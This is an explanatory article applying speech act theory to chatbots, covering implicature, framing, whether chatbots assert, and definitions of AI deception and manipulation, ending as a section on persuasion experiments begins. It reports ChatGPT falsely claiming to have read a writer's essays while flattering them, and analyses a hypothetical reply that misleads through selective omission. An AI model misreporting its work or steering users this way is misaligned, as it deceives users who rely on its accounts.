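# Perlocutionary effects of conversational AI: how chatbots change beliefs and actions beyond what they assert

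## The three parts of a speech act, applied to a chatbot's reply

A perlocutionary effect is an effect that an utterance has on the person who hears or reads it, such as a belief, feeling, decision or action. The term comes from speech act theory, the part of the philosophy of language that treats talking as a way of doing things. Speech act theorists distinguish this effect from the meaning of the words and from what the speaker does in uttering them, such as asking, promising or warning.

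The distinction matters for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because a person can read a reply in which every sentence is true and still come away with a false belief, or with a preference that none of the sentences argued for. A fact-checker would find no errors in such a reply. Detecting the effect requires examining how the reader changed, and then working out how much of the change came from the facts in the reply and how much from their selection, order and tone.

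### Austin's three acts

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1911–1960) drew the distinction in a series of lectures. It has since gained "something like canonical status", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin gives the example of a man who says "Shoot her!" to another. The locutionary act is saying those words with a particular meaning, where "shoot" means shoot and "her" refers to a certain woman. The illocutionary act is what the man does in saying them, which may be urging, advising or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what he achieves by saying them, such as persuading the other man or getting him to shoot.

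Philosophers call the type of an illocutionary act its force. A sentence's meaning does not determine its force. Someone who hears "It is going to charge" may know which animal the speaker means but not whether the sentence is a warning or a remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat.

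The word "hereby" gives a rough test for telling force from effect. A speaker can urge someone to shut the door by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but can't persuade them by saying "I hereby persuade you", because persuasion depends on how the listener responds.

### Convention, uptake and cause

For Austin, an illocutionary act rests on convention: people count certain words, in certain circumstances, as an order or a promise. The act also needs uptake, which means the hearer recognizes what the speaker said and with what force. A lifeguard who shouts at swimmers too far out to hear has tried to warn them and failed. Some acts need acceptance as well as recognition. A person who offers a $100 bet on an election, for example, has not made a bet until somebody takes it.

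Philosophers disagree about how far illocutionary force depends on convention. Some think it depends mainly on the speaker's intention to be understood in a certain way. On that view, it is unclear whether a speaker that may have no intentions, such as a chatbot, can perform illocutionary acts. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites two papers denying that chatbots perform them at all.

*Pragmatics beyond humans* cites two papers, one of which, by Reto Gubelmann, includes the qualification "for now" in its title. Perlocutionary effects can be studied without waiting for the outcome, because they depend on what an utterance causes in the hearer, which no convention guarantees. A speaker can intimidate someone with words, for example, but also by waving a stick. Austin added that words cause things in a different sense than a push does, because they work through the conventions of language.

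He also concluded that a judge who hears what someone said should be able to decide which locutionary and illocutionary acts the speaker performed, but not which perlocutionary ones. Similarly, someone reading a chat log can establish what a reply stated and can argue about whether it amounted to a warning. But whether the warning deterred the user is a fact about the user that the log may not contain.

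The effect also doesn't have to match anyone's intention. A speaker may aim at an effect that never comes, or produce one by accident. For example, someone who tells a friend what a plan would cost may unintentionally lead the friend to drop it. In Austin's example, "I tried to warn him but only succeeded in alarming him", the speaker produces a different effect from the one intended. The encyclopedia's entry on speech acts uses "perlocution" more narrowly, for the effects that a type of speech act is characteristically meant to produce. The wider use suits chatbots better because an observer can record what happened to a user without first deciding what, if anything, the chatbot was trying to do.

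### Searle's five classes

John Searle, a student of Austin's, thought that Austin's list of illocutionary acts sorted English verbs rather than acts. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, he built a new list around the point of each act and its "direction of fit", which he explained with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists match. If the detective wrote "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list. The shopper cannot fix a mistake in his shopping by changing his list, because his purchases were supposed to match it.

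| Class | Point of the act | Direction of fit | Example from a chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives, or assertives | Commits the speaker to the truth of something | Words to world | "This account pays 4% interest." |
| Directives | Tries to get the hearer to do something | World to words | "Compare the fees before you decide." |
| Commissives | Commits the speaker to a future action | World to words | "I'll keep my answers short from now on." |
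| Expressives | Expresses an attitude to something the speaker takes as fact | None | "Sorry about the mix-up." |
| Declarations | Makes something so by declaring it | Both | "I abbreviate 'annual percentage rate' to APR." |

Searle's directives include orders, invitations, suggestions and advice. He also counted questions, since someone who asks a question is trying to get an answer. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) classes most of what users type as directives. Representatives, by contrast, need not aim at any effect, since Searle held that a statement is not by definition an attempt to make someone believe it.

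*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that chatbots should not produce expressives, commissives or declarations. They argue that a chatbot has no inner psychology to express, cannot follow through on a promise beyond the conversation, and lacks the authority to marry people or open a meeting. Even if chatbots should not produce these speech acts, an apology from one may still soothe the person who reads it.

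### One reply at three levels

Suppose a user has £5,000 to put away and asks a chatbot which of two savings accounts to choose. The reply reads:

> The national deposit guarantee covers both accounts. Account A pays 4.0% interest a year and Account B pays 4.3%. With Account B, the bank can change the rate at any time, withdrawals can take up to three working days, and there is a fee if your balance falls below £500. Before you open Account B, ask yourself whether you are comfortable with these risks.

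All the facts in the reply are true. But suppose Account A has the same three conditions (a rate that can change, a three-day wait and a fee below £500), which the reply doesn't mention.

At the locutionary level, the reply makes six claims: one about the guarantee, one about each interest rate, and three about the conditions on Account B. It contains no claim that Account A is better or lacks those conditions.

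The illocutionary level is harder to classify. The opening sentences give information. The sentence about Account B's conditions is also phrased as information, but many readers would take it as a warning because it lists only drawbacks and leads straight into talk of risks. The last sentence is advice, a mild directive to think twice about Account B. It is less clear whether the reply also recommends Account A. No sentence in it does so explicitly, and philosophers disagree about similar cases between people. If someone asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?", some hear a suggestion to quit, while others hear a question that only reveals the speaker's hope.

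Between people, the speaker's intention helps determine the force of a sentence. For a chatbot's output, Corvi and colleagues instead locate meaning in the uptake of the human reader, who interprets the text by the same conventions that govern talk between people. In their view, the sentence about Account B works as a warning for a user who takes it as one. A drawback is that the same sentence could have a different force for two users who take it differently.

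At the perlocutionary level, the user comes to believe that Account B pays 4.3% and has three conditions, and wrongly believes that Account A is free of those conditions. The user grows uneasy about Account B and opens Account A. If the rates hold, the user earns £200 in interest in the first year, £15 less than Account B would have paid.

### Implicature, presupposition and framing

The false belief about Account A came from implicature, in which a hearer gathers from an utterance something its words do not state. The philosopher Paul Grice, who coined the term, gave an example in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark states only that the friend has not been to prison, but the speaker has implied something more, perhaps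 that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation.

Grice explained this by arguing that people expect one another to cooperate in conversation by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the purpose requires. The user asked for a comparison, and a cooperative adviser who knew that both accounts had a three-day wait would mention it for both. The user therefore concludes that only Account B has one. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly breaks one of these expectations is liable to mislead, and that surplus detail can also mislead because hearers assume it was included for a reason. The fee below £500 hardly matters to someone depositing £5,000, but including it in the reply suggests that it does.

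A speaker can cancel an implicature of this kind. Adding the sentence "Account A has the same conditions" would have done so without altering any of the six claims. The difference between stating and implying also affects blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a woman who is asked whether she is going to a party and replies that she has to work. If she does have to work but is going anyway, she may be guilty of misleading the person who asked, though not of lying.

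Grice tied implicature to what a speaker means, so applying the term to a chatbot's reply changes its meaning to what the reader has grounds to infer. Grice's principles are also poor at predicting which inferences people will draw. "Some athletes smoke" commonly suggests that not all do. By the same reasoning, it should suggest that "several athletes smoke" is false, but hardly anybody hears it that way. A close reading of a reply can therefore identify possible implicatures, but only evidence from users can show which ones they drew.

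A presupposition, by contrast, is something an utterance takes for granted. The standard example is the question "Have you cheated again?", because anyone who answers yes or no accepts that there was a first time. The last sentence of the savings reply works the same way. Whether or not users decide they are comfortable with "these risks", they have accepted that they are risks, when they might equally be the ordinary terms of a savings account. Hearers often accept presuppositions without pausing. *Pragmatic Accommodation* (2021) gives the example of a colleague who apologises by saying "my car wouldn't start this morning" to someone who had no idea that the colleague owned a car. Phrases that carry presuppositions are very common in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on presupposition includes names and even vocal stress, as in "HE set me free", which takes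 for granted that somebody did.

Framing is the choice of wording, order and emphasis for a given set of facts. "There is a fee if your balance falls below £500" and "There is no fee as long as you keep at least £500 in the account" describe the same rule, but the first emphasizes the fee and the second its absence. A frame may make the fee weigh more in the user's decision without leading them to infer any further fact. A correction that would cancel an implicature may therefore leave the frame's influence in place.

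### The effect beyond assertion

These routes produce the effect beyond assertion, which is the part of a change in a user that accepting the reply's stated claims would not produce by itself. One way to apply the definition is to compare the actual user with an imagined one who gets the six claims as a bare list, believes them all, and draws only the conclusions that follow from them. Anything more that the actual user comes to think, feel or do is the effect beyond assertion.

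The belief that Account B pays 4.3% is a perlocutionary effect, since reading the reply caused it, but it does not go beyond what the reply asserts, because the user got it by accepting a stated claim. The same is true of the belief that Account B pays more than Account A, which no sentence states but which follows from two of the claims. The belief that Account A has no withdrawal delay does go beyond what the reply asserts, because none of the six claims supports it. So does the user's unease, as far as it comes from the word "risks" and not from the delay itself.

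The cause of a user's choice of account is harder to identify. A user who may need the money at a day's notice could reject Account B because of the stated delay alone. Another might have accepted the delay had it appeared in a plain list, and rejected the account only because of the talk of risks. Both open Account A, and the bank's records show no difference between them. Separating the two influences requires experiments designed for the purpose.

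An effect beyond assertion can be useful. If Account A had really been free of the three conditions, the user's inference would have been correct and useful, even though the reply didn't state it. Conversely, a reply that misstated Account B's rate as 3.4% would mislead a trusting user through assertion alone.

### First-order and second-order effects

Perlocutionary effects also differ in when they occur. In their study of stereotyping and demeaning language, Corvi and colleagues call an effect first-order if it occurs when the system produces its output, and second-order if it occurs afterwards. On their account, an output that reproduces a harmful picture of a social group has the first-order effect of helping to entrench that picture. A change in somebody's beliefs or feelings can be of either order.

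In the savings case, the unease and mistaken belief that arise as the text appears on the screen are first-order effects. Opening Account A the next day and telling a sister a month later that Account B is risky are second-order effects. The boundary is a little blurred, since a user may read a reply as it appears but draw a conclusion from it only later. The distinction is still useful because a survey at the end of a chat can detect the unease but not the later conversation with the sister. Corvi and colleagues make a similar point about one long-run harm, people's withdrawal from public debate. They argue that researchers cannot measure it from a system's outputs alone and would probably have to study people's behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

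### Terms from experiments

An experiment on the savings reply might randomly assign 1,000 people to read one of two versions. Half would read the reply above, and the other half, the control group, would read a version that lists the three conditions for both accounts. Random assignment splits cautious people, rich people and people who distrust banks roughly equally between the groups, so any difference in what the groups do afterwards must come from the replies or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. The control group stands in for the counterfactual, which is what the people in the first group would have done had they read the other version.

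The control group determines which effect a study measures. Comparing people who read a one-sided reply with people who read a balanced one shows the effect of the one-sided presentation. Comparing them with people who read no reply would show the effect of the whole reply, including its facts.

Researchers report differences between percentages in percentage points. If 60% of those who read the one-sided reply choose Account A, compared with 45% of the control group, the difference is 15 percentage points. In relative terms, this is an increase of a third, since 15 is a third of 45, and the same result could appear in a headline as "33% more".

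Researchers often report effects on ratings in standard deviations. Suppose participants rate the safety of Account B from 0 to 100, and the average is 58 in the control group and 52 among those who read the one-sided reply. Whether six points is a lot depends on how much people's ratings vary. The standard deviation measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. If it is 20 points, the difference is 6 divided by 20, or 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 62% of the control group would rate Account B as safer than the other group's average, compared with 50% if the two versions had the same effect.

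## Whether a chatbot can assert, deceive or manipulate without intentions

If a bank clerk had written the reply about the two savings accounts, a customer who later read the small print would want to know whether the clerk had meant to mislead. The clerk would have been careless if they forgot that Account A had the same three conditions, but deceitful if they left the conditions out to steer the customer. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot means anything by its output, so the same question about a chatbot may have no answer. Most of their disagreement concerns assertion, the act of stating something as true, and a philosopher's position on assertion affects what they can say about deception and manipulation.

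### The case that chatbots assert

According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an AI assistant makes an assertive statement about the world when it answers a user's question about the weather in London with "It's raining". Many philosophers agree, and *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists works taking this view going back to 2010.

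*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots can make assertions. First, a chatbot's function is to give informative answers. Developers fine-tune it for this, which means training a general text predictor further, and people keep using it because its answers are informative often enough. Many theories describe assertion as speech that aims at truth in roughly this way. Second, chatbots produce output in different modes. Researchers worry when a chatbot presents a falsehood as a fact, which they call hallucination, but not when a user asks for a short story and the story is untrue. Their complaint makes sense only if some outputs present things as facts and others don't. Third, when a user challenges a claim, the chatbot often defends it with reasons or withdraws it, much as a person who had asserted it would.

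The main objection to the idea that chatbots make assertions is that a sentence can be produced without being asserted. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has asserted nothing, and neither have ants that spell it out in the sand by accident. On the usual account, belief and intention are missing. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. On this view, a machine that can't decide or believe could assert only in an impoverished sense.

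Two other philosophers, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, reply that theories of assertion are modelled too closely on humans and should be loosened. Williams and Bayne doubt that this will work, since Cappelen and Dever haven't developed the looser theory or shown that it would be better than existing ones. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* argues more modestly that even if sceptics call the output "quasi-assertion", the label doesn't show that quasi-assertion is an inhuman form of communication. The paper still concludes, on other grounds, that current models can't assert.

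### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, focus on the social rules of asserting rather than on belief. On their account, a speaker can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and if the people who deal with the speaker can sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text doesn't meet the first requirement, because its outputs are supposed to be probable. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn conclude that such a model can't assert either, because nobody can sanction it.

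For Butlin and Viebahn, a speaker can be sanctioned only if people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users do keep track of how far they can trust a chatbot, and human ratings during training do shape its later output, but nothing seems to be bad for the chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer with a feedback button, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to its reputation, in a way, but it would be odd to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. They think a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before a loss of credibility could hurt it, and they see little reason to believe that current chatbots meet either condition.

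This makes assertion depend on questions about machine consciousness that nobody yet knows how to settle. But it fits the savings case. A user who discovers the omission can press a thumbs-down button or cancel a subscription. The cancellation costs the developer money, but as far as anyone can tell, it does not harm the model.

### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne find strong evidence on both sides of the question of whether chatbots can assert, and they think it is a mistake to insist on a yes or a no. They give the example of a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today. She may only half understand the word, she can't reason much about what her parent knows, and she has no reputation to lose, but she is partway to asserting that she went to the zoo. They call this proto-assertion and put chatbots in the same category, though with different strengths, such as following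 the norms of assertion much better than a toddler does.

Their case rests partly on experiments on the internal states of language models. They cite a 2024 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark of two models from the LLaMA family, which found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether an input sentence was true. When the researchers shifted that activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Such states function somewhat like beliefs. Another group found compact internal states that determine which task a model performs, such as naming a country's capital or translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering them. These states look a little like intentions. The evidence that models can reason about other people's minds was weaker, and the more detailed studies up to 2024 found this ability brittle.

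Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who have written on what machines might mean, deny that speech acts come in degrees. They hold that a speaker either does or doesn't promise, assert or bet. Williams and Bayne answer that children surely learn to assert bit by bit, so we need a category between babble and full assertion anyway. They also notice that the self-cleaning thermometer meets the same two conditions on sanctions as a chatbot, so a broad enough concept of proto-assertion might have to include it. A defender of the concept could reply that the thermometer never gives reasons or withdraws a claim, but it is unclear how many such features are enough.

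### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to explain how people can learn from chatbots. On most theories of meaning, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because no communicative intention lies behind it and the system isn't following the conventions of a language. Yet a user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has in some sense acquired knowledge. Mallory proposes that the user is playing a game of make-believe in which a fictional character answers the question.

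The theory borrows from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who called the objects used in games of make-believe props. A banana can serve as the dagger that kills Caesar, even if nobody intended it for that use. Some games are useful for what they convey about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but the listener learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks people use pocket calculators in the same way, treating marks on a screen as answers, and that chatbots are a more elaborate case.

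In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum concluded that a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory interprets the story differently. He points out that a deluded secretary would have had to believe that a new form of life existed, that she was among the first people to meet it, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She was more likely typing about private matters and wanted privacy. People can respond emotionally to a program without being deluded, just as theatregoers can cry at a character's death.

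Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's theory treats chatbots as no different from calculators, except that chatbots are more convincing props. Mallory concedes that some people are deluded about the bots they talk to, so the theory covers only some users.

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) identifies another limit to treating chatbot output as make-believe. Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions is useful because, when the chatbot is right, the user learns something about the world, such as when a film starts. An apology, however, is about the speaker's own responsibility and regret. When a user complained to Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130, it replied that it was sorry and understood how frustrating that must be. A user who pretends that this is a real apology learns only about an imaginary apologizer, not about the world.

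The effects of make-believe can be real all the same. The theatregoer sheds actual tears, and the savings customer moves actual money.

### Meaning without a speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have meaning even if the chatbot has no mind. They distinguish what a sentence means from whether anybody means something by it. If Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", they argue, the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They attribute this to the social conventions and mechanical processing that also underlie human language. People's words sometimes differ from what they had in mind too, but someone who says "left" while thinking "right" has still said "left".

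Their main example is an exchange that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose which essays to send to a literary agent, and had given it links to them. It praised her writing lavishly. When she asked whether it was actually reading the essays, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." ChatGPT had not retrieved the texts, and the lines it quoted were not hers. Critics can call the reply false only if they accept that its words have their ordinary meaning. The praise raises a further problem, because a word like "stunning" normally expresses the speaker's own taste and implies that the speaker has read the piece.

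Stone and Stojnić oppose a long-standing view, held by philosophers in Grice's tradition, that communication depends on intentions. Some of these philosophers hold that even a name refers to something only if the speaker means to repeat a word that others have used. Stone and Stojnić's position suits the study of perlocutionary effects because it allows the six claims in the savings reply to be true or false, whatever produced them. It doesn't settle what happens at the illocutionary level, and they explicitly leave aside whether Claude itself means anything by its output.

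### No agent, no act

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that a chatbot performs an action when it produces a sentence. Williams and Bayne count Reto Gubelmann among the philosophers who argue that a chatbot's output can't be assertion because chatbots lack intentions. The proposed test is whether the system could get something wrong on purpose. A police officer can misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number. If a chatbot can't make the second kind of error, its errors are malfunctions and its successes aren't actions either. Marks and Tegmark's research suggests looking for the difference inside the model, which might mark a sentence as false and output it anyway.

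In *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, Rosen and Dale (2024) base their case for the sceptical view on how models learn. Children learn language to change something around them, and much of their early talk is requests. A language model learns to predict the next word, and human feedback then tunes the predictions toward answers that people find acceptable. Rosen and Dale see nothing in that process that would produce intentional language use, and they think anyone who claims otherwise needs extraordinary evidence.

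The researchers then used ChatGPT as a control group for human intention. They collected about 179 comments from Reddit forums on Star Wars, Star Trek and dogs, along with 4,045 human replies, and had ChatGPT 3.5 generate 537 replies to the same comments in the style of a forum member. They estimated how much of the original comment's content each reply preserved, using an entropy score that rises as a reply differs more from the comment. ChatGPT's replies stayed closer to the comments than the human replies did, scoring 2.71 bits lower after adjusting for differences such as forum and comment length.

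Rosen and Dale attribute the gap to illocutionary intent. It could just as well come from the prompt, which told ChatGPT to respond to the comment in no more than a paragraph, or from tendencies specific to that model. They also designed the study on the assumption that ChatGPT has no such intent, so the result can't be evidence for that assumption.

### Speaking for the company, and the responsibility gap

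If the chatbot isn't the speaker, somebody else may be. Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that a machine speaks much as an eight-year-old does when her father sends her to buy flour. When she asks for the flour, she is making her father's request. Green and Michel similarly proposed in 2022 that the engineers and organizations behind a system are the ones ultimately responsible. The idea works well for narrow systems. If a police department uses software to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for all of them, it makes sense to say that the department fined the drivers.

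The proxy account fits a general chatbot less well, because nobody at the company has read the reply about Account B, let alone endorsed it. Williams and Bayne also repeat a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, and treating a chatbot this way makes it equivalent to a talking clock. A chatbot is more like a spokesperson who is free to choose the words, but a spokesperson also makes assertions of their own, about what the principal thinks. This brings back all the requirements about understanding and belief that the proxy account was supposed to avoid.

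In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr asks who owes what to whom. A person who tells a neighbour that the bank opens on Sundays owes it to that neighbour to be right. If the bank is closed, the neighbour can demand an excuse, but a stranger normally can't. Löhr imagines a household assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. If the owner uses it to order chocolate and receives socks, the proxy account works, because Amazon made the contract and owes the chocolate. But if Alexa wrongly reports that the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at six and dinner is cold, Amazon can reply that it sold a device that learns from its mistakes and that the device is working as advertised. Its engineers didn't choose the sentence about the sun and couldn't have predicted it.

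The owner therefore has a false statement or a broken promise and nobody to hold responsible for it. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. One response is to deny that the output is speech at all, but that leaves people without words for what chatbots do, since "stated", "promised" and "apologized" all imply commitments. Löhr prefers to broaden the notion of responsibility so that a chatbot can bear it. This raises the problem of sanctions again, because it is hard to see what holding a chatbot responsible would mean if nothing is good or bad for it.

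The gap may also be narrower than Löhr suggests. The argument depends on the product changing after the sale in ways its maker can't inspect, and on the user accepting this as an excuse. But a company that can't foresee a particular sentence may still foresee that its product will produce sentences of that kind. Löhr agrees that Amazon would be liable for a defective product if the errors went on for months. The remaining gap is that no one owes the particular user a personal explanation or apology, though the savings customer might care more about recovering the £15.

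### What the dispute changes for perlocution

None of these positions gives a reason to doubt that chatbots change people. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, which applies the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory, denies that chatbots are proper communicative agents but holds that they affect the communicative agency of the people who use them. A sceptic about assertion can likewise accept every experimental result on persuasion. If random assignment shows that one version of the savings reply leads 15 percentage points more people to choose Account A, that result holds whether or not the reply contains assertions.

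Austin's scheme needs a small adjustment. A perlocutionary act requires a speaker, so without one there is strictly no such act. The text still has effects, which is a reason to talk about perlocutionary effects rather than acts.

Researchers can't ignore illocution altogether, though, because users' beliefs about it may change the effect. A reader who takes the sentence about Account B as a warning from something that has checked both accounts will probably give it more weight than a reader who sees it as plausible-sounding text. So a kind of uptake can influence a reader even if the chatbot performed no act for the reader to recognize. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same reply and varying only what they are told about how the chatbot produced it.

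The dispute matters more for deciding who is responsible. On the proxy account, the developer, or perhaps a bank that put the chatbot on its website, misled the savings customer. On Mallory's account, the complaint is closer to one about a faulty gauge, and the user might share the blame for relying on it too heavily. If chatbots are full asserters, the chatbot itself has broken a norm, though it is unclear what should follow from that. Courts and regulators can assign liability without settling the dispute, as they do for other products.

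### Deception and manipulation with and without intent

Persuasion is a neutral word for influencing someone through communication, but calling a reply deceptive or manipulative is usually a criticism. Traditional definitions of deception require an intention to cause a false belief. On those definitions, the savings reply was deceptive only if the chatbot, or someone who configured it, intended to cause the mistake about Account A. Without that requirement, the reply counts as deceptive, but so does any innocent remark that a listener misunderstands.

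Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One misleading reply about savings accounts wouldn't show that a chatbot is deceptive in this sense, but a thousand replies that all hid the drawbacks of the same bank's account might.

Accounts of manipulation divide in a similar way. The philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives an influential account based on intent. It holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should fit the evidence, for example, and a fear should fit the danger. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator accepts. If a nervous flyer who sincerely overestimates the danger talks a friend out of a plane trip, the friend ends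 up too frightened, but the flyer hasn't manipulated anyone because the flyer believes the fear fits the danger. A travel agent who knows the real odds and stokes the same fear to sell a train ticket is manipulating the customer.

Under Noggle's test, a bank that told its chatbot to dwell on the drawbacks of a rival's account would be manipulating customers through the chatbot. If the chatbot had instead learned to do this in training because human raters liked cautious-sounding answers, there might be no manipulator, even though customers would read the same words.

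Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, try to keep the idea of intent without requiring a mind. They call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Training can create such an incentive. For example, a model rewarded for keeping people in conversation has an incentive to make them want to stay, whether or not it wants anything itself. A single transcript can rarely show that a system meets this definition, because an investigator has to see how the system behaves as circumstances change, such as whether it stops flattering the user when flattery no longer lengthens the chat.

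Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, describes manipulators as careless because they aim at some result without caring whether their method shows the other person any reasons for it. This resembles what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech made without regard for whether it is true. Magnus and colleagues list half a dozen works that apply Frankfurt's term to chatbots. Carelessness is easier to attribute to a company than to a model. A developer that trains a chatbot to sell subscriptions, and never checks how it sells them, fits Klenk's description even if it has no wish to deceive.

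### Process harm and outcome harm

Definitions of manipulation can also be based on method instead of intent. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls a system rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it relies on exploiting people's biases and mental shortcuts or on misrepresenting information. The paper also distinguishes process harm, which lies in how a system influences someone, from outcome harm, which lies in what the person ends up believing or doing.

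In the savings case, the outcome harm is the £15 in lost interest. The process harm is that the customer based the choice on a difference between the accounts that doesn't exist. If Bank B had cut its rate a week later, so that Account A paid more, the customer would have gained money and suffered no outcome harm, but the choice would have been no better informed. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm, as when a chatbot gives accurate evidence for a sensible investment that then loses half its value.

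Outcomes are easier to count, but they depend partly on luck, and people disagree about what is good for a user. A customer who values a quiet life might think £15 a fair price for not having to compare accounts again. Judging the process avoids these problems but risks counting ordinary communication as manipulation, because mental shortcuts are everywhere. Every reply has to put one account first, and readers may give that one more weight. A doctor who tells a smoker about one patient's lung cancer is relying on vivid cases to move people more than statistics do, and few would call that manipulation. To exclude such cases, a process definition must distinguish shortcuts that lead people toward good reasons from those that lead them away, which a list of techniques alone can't do.

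The choice of definition affects what researchers and regulators look for. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments measure a model's tactics separately from changes in users, and the EU's AI Act covers certain techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. A process definition is the most practical for studying perlocutionary effects, since researchers can examine the text and test its influence without first proving anything about the model's mind. Intent still matters for blame, but it is often easier to find in a system's instructions, its training targets or a company's emails than in the model.

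### Rules about statements and rules about impressions

Developers have had to write honesty rules while these questions remain unsettled. Stone and Stojnić quote a 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, in which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ask that models not "fabricate information or mislead the user". The savings reply shows that a model can follow the first half of that rule and break the second, since it misleads the user without fabricating anything.

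The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models counts it as deception when Claude intentionally creates a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasize out of compassion, as long as the result doesn't mislead. The constitution also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency. As a check, it suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

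The honesty norms in the same document apply only to sincere assertions, so they don't cover role-play or a one-sided essay that the user requested. The exemption is sensible, but it depends on some of Claude's outputs being sincere assertions, or close enough to be treated differently from fiction. Someone who doubts that chatbots can assert anything could accept the rule only by reading "sincere assertion" as a label for a type of text.

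The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, had similar rules. By default, a model should not mislead users by intentionally saying untrue things or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. A separate rule forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example by emphasizing some points selectively or omitting viewpoints.

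Both companies' rules use words such as "intentionally", "deliberately" and "agenda". A strict reading would excuse the savings reply if the chatbot left out Account A's conditions because of some quirk of training, even though the customer would be no better off. The people or models that grade a chatbot's replies during training mostly judge from text. They can penalize a misleading omission without deciding whether it was deliberate, so intent matters less in training than the wording of the rules suggests.

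Rules about impressions are much harder to enforce than rules about statements. A reviewer could check the six claims in the savings reply against the banks' terms in a few minutes. To judge the impression those claims leave, the reviewer has to predict what readers will infer, which varies from reader to reader. No reply can prevent every wrong inference, and adding enough conditions to attempt it would make the important ones harder to notice.

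Making the statements true may not solve the problem either. Much of what ChatGPT told Guinzburg was false because it described a sensitive reader who had been moved by her essays. Stone and Stojnić argue that it would be no improvement to redesign chatbots so that they expressed the same things through mechanisms that made them true. They want designers to understand much more about the effects chatbots have on people.

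## Experiments in which the chatbot openly argues for a view

Most of the experimental evidence on how chatbots change people concerns open persuasion, in which the chatbot visibly argues for a position. These experiments are poor evidence about quiet influence like that in the savings reply. But they are useful for finding how much of an argument's effect comes from its claims, because researchers can tell a model to use many facts or none and measure how much the listener's view changes.

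Nearly all of these experiments use the same basic design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with a model told to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group usually chats about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points.

### Conversation against a written message

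*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants needed only two exchanges to collect their fee, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

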